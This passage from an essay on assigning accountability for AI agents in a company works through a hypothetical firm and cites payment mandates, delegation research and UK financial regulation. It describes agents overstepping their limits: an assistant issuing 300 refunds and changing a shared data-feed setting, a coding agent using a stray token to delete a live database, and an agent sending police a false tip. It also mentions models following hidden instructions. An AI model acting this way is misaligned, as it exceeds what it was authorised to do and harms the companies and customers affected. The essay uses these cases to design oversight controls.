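1. The head of purchasing approves two open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. They might allow only coffee machines, up to £5,000, until six o'clock. They also contain a key that ties them to this agent.
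2. The agent picks a supplier, and the supplier signs a statement of the exact order, 60 machines for £4,800.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that order and sends them along with the open ones.
4. The supplier checks the order against the limits, and the payment companies check the payment.
5. The supplier and the payment processor each return a signed receipt, whether they accept or refuse.

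Ordinary code has to make these checks, because a language model might misread a limit or follow a hidden instruction. The screen on which the buyer approves the limits can't rely on a language model either. If the parties later disagree, the mandates and receipts show what the buyer authorised and what each party saw. The agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that it can't spend the same £5,000 twice.

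AP2 covers purchases, so it would not help with refunds or the data feed. Version 0.2 also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another. A valid signature doesn't prove that an employee had the company's permission to spend the money.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), applies a similar idea to tasks of all kinds. Agents would have standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but for high-stakes work they would get permission only for the duration of the task. The paper also proposes "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority.

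Brackwater's assistant can't take the framework's first option, accepting liability, because it owns nothing. A vendor might accept liability for an agent it supplies, but an agent built in-house would have to take the second option, which is to stop and ask. This option needs little new technology, but the framework has not been tested.

Whoever signs the mandate would own the task. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that an employee who is delegated a job takes on responsibility along with the power to do it, whereas a program takes on only the power, so the responsibility stays with the human. This is a good argument against blaming the assistant, but it doesn't establish which human is responsible. The deliveries manager started the task without any authority over refunds. The signer therefore needs authority over everything in the mandate.

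For the late deliveries, Brackwater would need one permission to investigate and a second to act, because nobody could write the terms of the second until the assistant had found the cause. The greatest danger is a vague mandate. If someone senior signed "stop the complaints about late deliveries" with no cap on the total, all 300 refunds would look authorised. A mandate's effects may also continue after it expires. The new setting in the data feed would still be hiding resaleable goods a month later, when the person who signed might have left.

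### The system that receives the request

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) uses Promise Theory, a way of analysing how independent parts cooperate, to argue that whoever accepts an output is responsible for accepting it. Under this Downstream Principle, the agent is responsible for acting on the model's suggestion, and a tool is responsible for allowing the agent's request. Burgess still holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible for the agent.

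At Brackwater, the principle points to the payment system, which could have rejected the refunds. That is a good reason to put limits there, because a limit in the receiving system works whatever the agent is trying to do. It is a weaker reason to hold the finance systems team responsible for the loss, because the team's system received 300 valid requests for £150 each and had no information that would justify rejecting any of them.

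Reid and colleagues suggest, more practically, deciding in advance which roles will be accountable, such as system owners or the people who maintain a control. An investigator then doesn't need to find one decisive mistake. This suits the data feed well because the supply systems team understands the feed, can block a change to it, and will still be running it next year.

But the coffee machine plan touched systems belonging to three teams. Each team could protect its own system without anyone asking whether the plan was sensible. Burgess concedes that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique end, so the principle may not identify a single owner.

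### Processes and platforms

An end-to-end process owner, who is responsible for everything from a customer's order to its delivery, would be better placed to answer for the agent's plan as a whole. Reid and colleagues also want an identifiable person to answer for an agent's actions, its safeguards and the business process it carries out.

Larger units have fewer boundaries, but they still have some. Suppose a company groups 20 use cases into four processes of five. Only 40 of the 190 possible pairs of use cases fall inside one process. Real requests will stay inside a process more often than this suggests, since managers mostly ask about their own work. But a request that crosses two processes still has two owners, which is the original problem. The payment log won't show which process a refund belongs to either, unless someone adds a field for it.

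A platform team runs the software through which agents reach their tools. IMDA calls this software an AI gateway, and MSD, the pharmaceutical company, is putting its policy checks there. Brackwater's gateway could record every call, detect 300 refunds in five minutes and pause the assistant. This gives the platform team a more complete view of what agents do than the owner of any other unit would have.

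The platform team could count the refunds but couldn't tell whether the customers deserved them. It might end up making business decisions for every department only because it controls the gateway. A mistake in its rules could affect every agent at once. Agents built into vendors' products may never pass through the gateway.

### A senior executive

The UK has required named executives to answer for financial firms' activities since 2016, when it introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. According to *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, confidence in the oversight of the industry was low at the time, after the financial crisis.

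*SYSC 26 Senior managers and certification regime*, a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook, covers banks, many insurers and the larger firms in the rest of the financial industry. These firms must always have at least one senior manager with overall responsibility for each activity, business area and management function. The FCA intends this to leave no gaps. The chief executive would be responsible for anything a firm forgot to allocate, but the FCA wants firms to allocate responsibilities deliberately and write them down.

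The regime requires an unusually thorough written record. Firms that must keep a map of management responsibilities have to list who is responsible for what. If they share or divide certain FCA-prescribed responsibilities between managers, they also have to explain why. A similar rule at Brackwater would have required somebody to explain why three people each owned part of the assistant's work. When someone temporarily covers for a senior manager, the regime also lets the firm give the absent manager's responsibilities to an employee who isn't a senior manager.

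Brackwater could copy the idea, even though it isn't a financial firm, and make the operations director responsible for refunds, purchasing and IT. The whole plan would then have an owner, if all three departments reported to that director. If purchasing reported to the finance director, the plan would span two executives' areas of responsibility.

However, an executive can have overall responsibility for an area without controlling it day to day. Overall responsibility means being ultimately responsible, under the board and chief executive, for managing or supervising the area and reporting to the board about it. An executive could meet that description and still learn about the £45,000 from a monthly report.

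Regulators are still working out how the regime applies to agents. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) expects firms and consumers to delegate more financial decisions to AI. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that the review considers the regime robust for less autonomous uses but asks the FCA to clarify what happens once decisions are distributed across systems. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) says they need clearer guidance on what those steps are.

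In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples did little to clarify what regulators expect. Six days later, the FCA published expectations specifically for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

### How the seven compare

The ratings below are original judgements, based on how each unit would handle the coffee machine plan.

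| Unit | Exists first | Covers every action | One person | Can see and stop | In the record | Survives staff changes | Cheap at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use case | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Task under a mandate | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| System acted on | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
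| End-to-end process | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Agent platform | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senior executive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The senior executive passes the most tests, failing only the most important one. Only the person who signs a mandate both sees the whole plan and has the authority to judge it, but mandates take the most effort to run. No single unit passes all seven tests, so it makes sense to combine several.

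### A combined arrangement

The arrangement below is original analysis. Its parts come from existing practice and published proposals, but the combination has no track record. It has four rules:

- **Standing owner.** Every agent has one. This person answers for the agent's tools and settings, and for anything it does outside a valid mandate.
- **Mandate.** Every task that changes something needs one, with a purpose, a total, a list of permitted systems and an end time. The signer must have authority over everything in it and answers for the plan.
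- **Veto.** A system's owner can refuse a deletion or a change to a shared setting, and can approve routine changes in advance. The owner also takes charge of any lasting change once the mandate expires.
- **Crossing rule.** When a plan would change something and uses tools from more than one use case, the software pauses and one person takes over the mandate. For plans of up to £5,000 that leave shared settings alone, this is the department head who bears most of the cost. The operations director takes the rest.

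Every action is either inside a mandate or outside one, so someone always answers for the plan. The supply systems team's veto does not make it another owner of the plan, because the team answers only for what it lets into its own system. The directors would have to authorize department heads to sign for small plans that involve other departments. They should also treat any tool that appears in no approval, such as the function that edits the data feed, as belonging to a second use case.

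The table runs the deliveries manager's request through these rules, with the head of the in-house AI team as the assistant's standing owner.

| Step | What the software records | Whom it calls |
|---|---|---|
| The deliveries manager asks for an end to the complaints | The request, the manager's name and permission to read orders and stock levels | Nobody |
| The assistant finds 360 late orders and an empty warehouse, and proposes refunds, a purchase and a correction to the data feed | What it read, the proposed changes and a cost of up to £54,000 | The operations director |
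| The director lets it read supplier prices, and it returns with a fuller plan | A total of £49,800, the new supplier's name and the 60 addresses it would receive | The operations director |
| The director signs a smaller plan, in which customers choose between waiting and a refund | The purpose, a refund total of £5,000, the permitted systems and an end time two days away | Nobody |
| The assistant proposes the new setting | The setting and every product it affects | The supply systems team, which corrects only the coffee machine's stock |
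| A 34th customer chooses a refund | £4,950 already paid | The operations director |

Brackwater might still pay most of the £45,000 if nearly all the customers want their money back, but a director would have seen the total and chosen to pay it. The purchase would wait until the head of purchasing had checked the supplier and agreed how it would protect customers' addresses.

A manager could get around the crossing rule by asking for refunds on Monday and machines on Tuesday, because each task would stay inside one use case. The software could link tasks that involve the same orders, though a determined manager might find another way to avoid the rule. The head of customer service could ask for 300 refunds within a single use case, so the total in the mandate matters even for ordinary tasks. None of the four rules would detect unequal treatment of similar customers.

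The PocketOS incident is a harder test of the combined arrangement. The company's coding agent used a stray token to delete the live database at its hosting provider, Railway. A mandate would have recorded who requested the agent's routine job and limited that job to the test environment. But Railway checked only whether the token was valid, so a mandate in PocketOS's own records would not have stopped the deletion.

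The record would have helped after the deletion. Because the deletion was outside the mandate, the coding agent's standing owner would have to answer for it inside PocketOS, rather than the person who requested a routine job. Naming either of them would not settle the dispute between PocketOS and Railway, which depends largely on their contract and the law.

PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by letting the agent reach only the credentials issued for its mandate. Railway could have prevented it by holding the request until the live database's owner agreed. Railway's extended 48-hour delay now gives an owner time to veto a request, as long as somebody tells them about it. The crossing rule probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the agent was doing one ordinary coding job.

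### Owners in name only

Even if a company adopted all four rules, its operations director could still sign 20 plans an afternoon without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people in long delegation chains can keep nominal authority but lose any real connection to the result. They suggest making approval harder when stakes or uncertainty are high, for example by asking for a written justification, and letting low-risk work through without interruption.

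Written justifications can also become routine. Brackwater would learn more by planting errors, such as a plan that refunds customers whose orders have already arrived, and by timing how quickly a standing owner can stop a harmless task. An owner who repeatedly fails these tests needs fewer plans to review, better information or more authority. If none of these helps, the company should give the agent less to do.

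The directors also have to accept that some losses will have an owner who did nothing wrong. For example, the operations director might approve a sensible plan, and the new supplier might go bankrupt the next day. Answering for a plan means explaining it and putting things right, but it shouldn't automatically mean punishment, or careful people will refuse to sign.

### Slow approvals and long lists of agents

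Mandates take time, and an agent that waits a day for a signature may lose much of its value. Tomašev and colleagues propose a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip the full procedure. For these tasks, Brackwater's department heads could sign standard terms once a month, and the software could use them to fill in each mandate.

In the earlier example, the director would need more than 13 hours to review the 80 requests a day that cross use cases. If 60 of them fell under standard terms, 16 went to department heads for five minutes each, and four went to the director for ten minutes each, the reviews would take two hours in total, including 40 minutes of the director's time. These proportions are invented, so a company would have to measure its own. It would also need a daily total for the small tasks, because 60 payments of £90 come to £5,400.

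Some delay is worth accepting. The coffee machine customers had waited up to five weeks, so another hour would hardly have mattered. A fraud team that needs to freeze an account within seconds can't wait for a signature, so it should agree in advance on what its agent may do.

Standing owners face a different limit, which is how many agents one person can oversee. Someone who spent ten minutes a month on each of 300 agents would need 50 hours a month, more than a full working week. Managers of people face the same limit, known as the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues find no universal number for it, because it depends on how complex the work is, how reliable the workers are and how serious errors are.

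Grouping agents by design would reduce the load. If 200 of the 300 are copies of the same refund agent, the owner can review one set of instructions and tools instead of 200. Reid and colleagues point out that copies also share their flaws, so one error can appear in all of them at once. The copies should therefore have a single owner, who can correct them together. Brackwater should also give each agent an end date and shut it down unless its owner renews it. Any sub-agents should stop when the agent that created them does, because a forgotten one might otherwise keep running unmonitored.

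### Agents that cross company boundaries

Everything so far assumes Brackwater can make its own agents and systems follow the rules. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The last column applies the combined arrangement to each tier.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | Brackwater's assistant passes work to its refund agent | All four rules |
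| Federated governance | Several organisations, under a shared framework | The purchasing agent deals with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace | Brackwater's own rules, plus any mandates the other companies agree to check |
| Open environments | No central authority | An unknown agent sends a complaint to the refund agent | Brackwater's rules for what it sends and accepts |

In a marketplace with shared rules, a supplier could check a signed mandate before accepting an order, much as AP2 intends. Contracts would cover the rest of the chain. If the supplier's agent hired a courier's agent and the machines went missing, Brackwater would claim against the supplier, and the supplier would claim against the courier. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same pattern for AI agents, in which each company checks its subcontractor's work and passes on signed evidence.

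This saves Brackwater from finding an owner inside the courier's company. However, Brackwater still needs someone of its own to answer for choosing the supplier, and the arrangement is only as reliable as the weakest contract in it. Brackwater would recover very little of a £4,800 claim from a supplier with no money, even if the record were clear.

In open environments, there may be no contract and nothing that names the agent's owner. The Philadelphia police could not have called the owner of the agent that sent them a false tip, because nothing in the form identified the agent. Brackwater could at least require agents that act on strangers' websites to identify the company and give a contact address, and forbid them from submitting forms that nobody has approved.

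Burgess's principle is most useful at this boundary because Brackwater controls only the receiving side. If an unknown agent claims a refund, Brackwater can't investigate that agent's mandate, but it can check the order and refuse to pay. The head of customer service would be accountable for the company's conditions for accepting such claims.

Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier through its own decisions about where to deploy agents. This is true when a company sends its purchasing agent to deal with strangers, but less true of its refund agent, which deals with another agent whenever a customer uses one to write a complaint. The company needs an owner for that exchange even if it never chose to have its agent deal with another.
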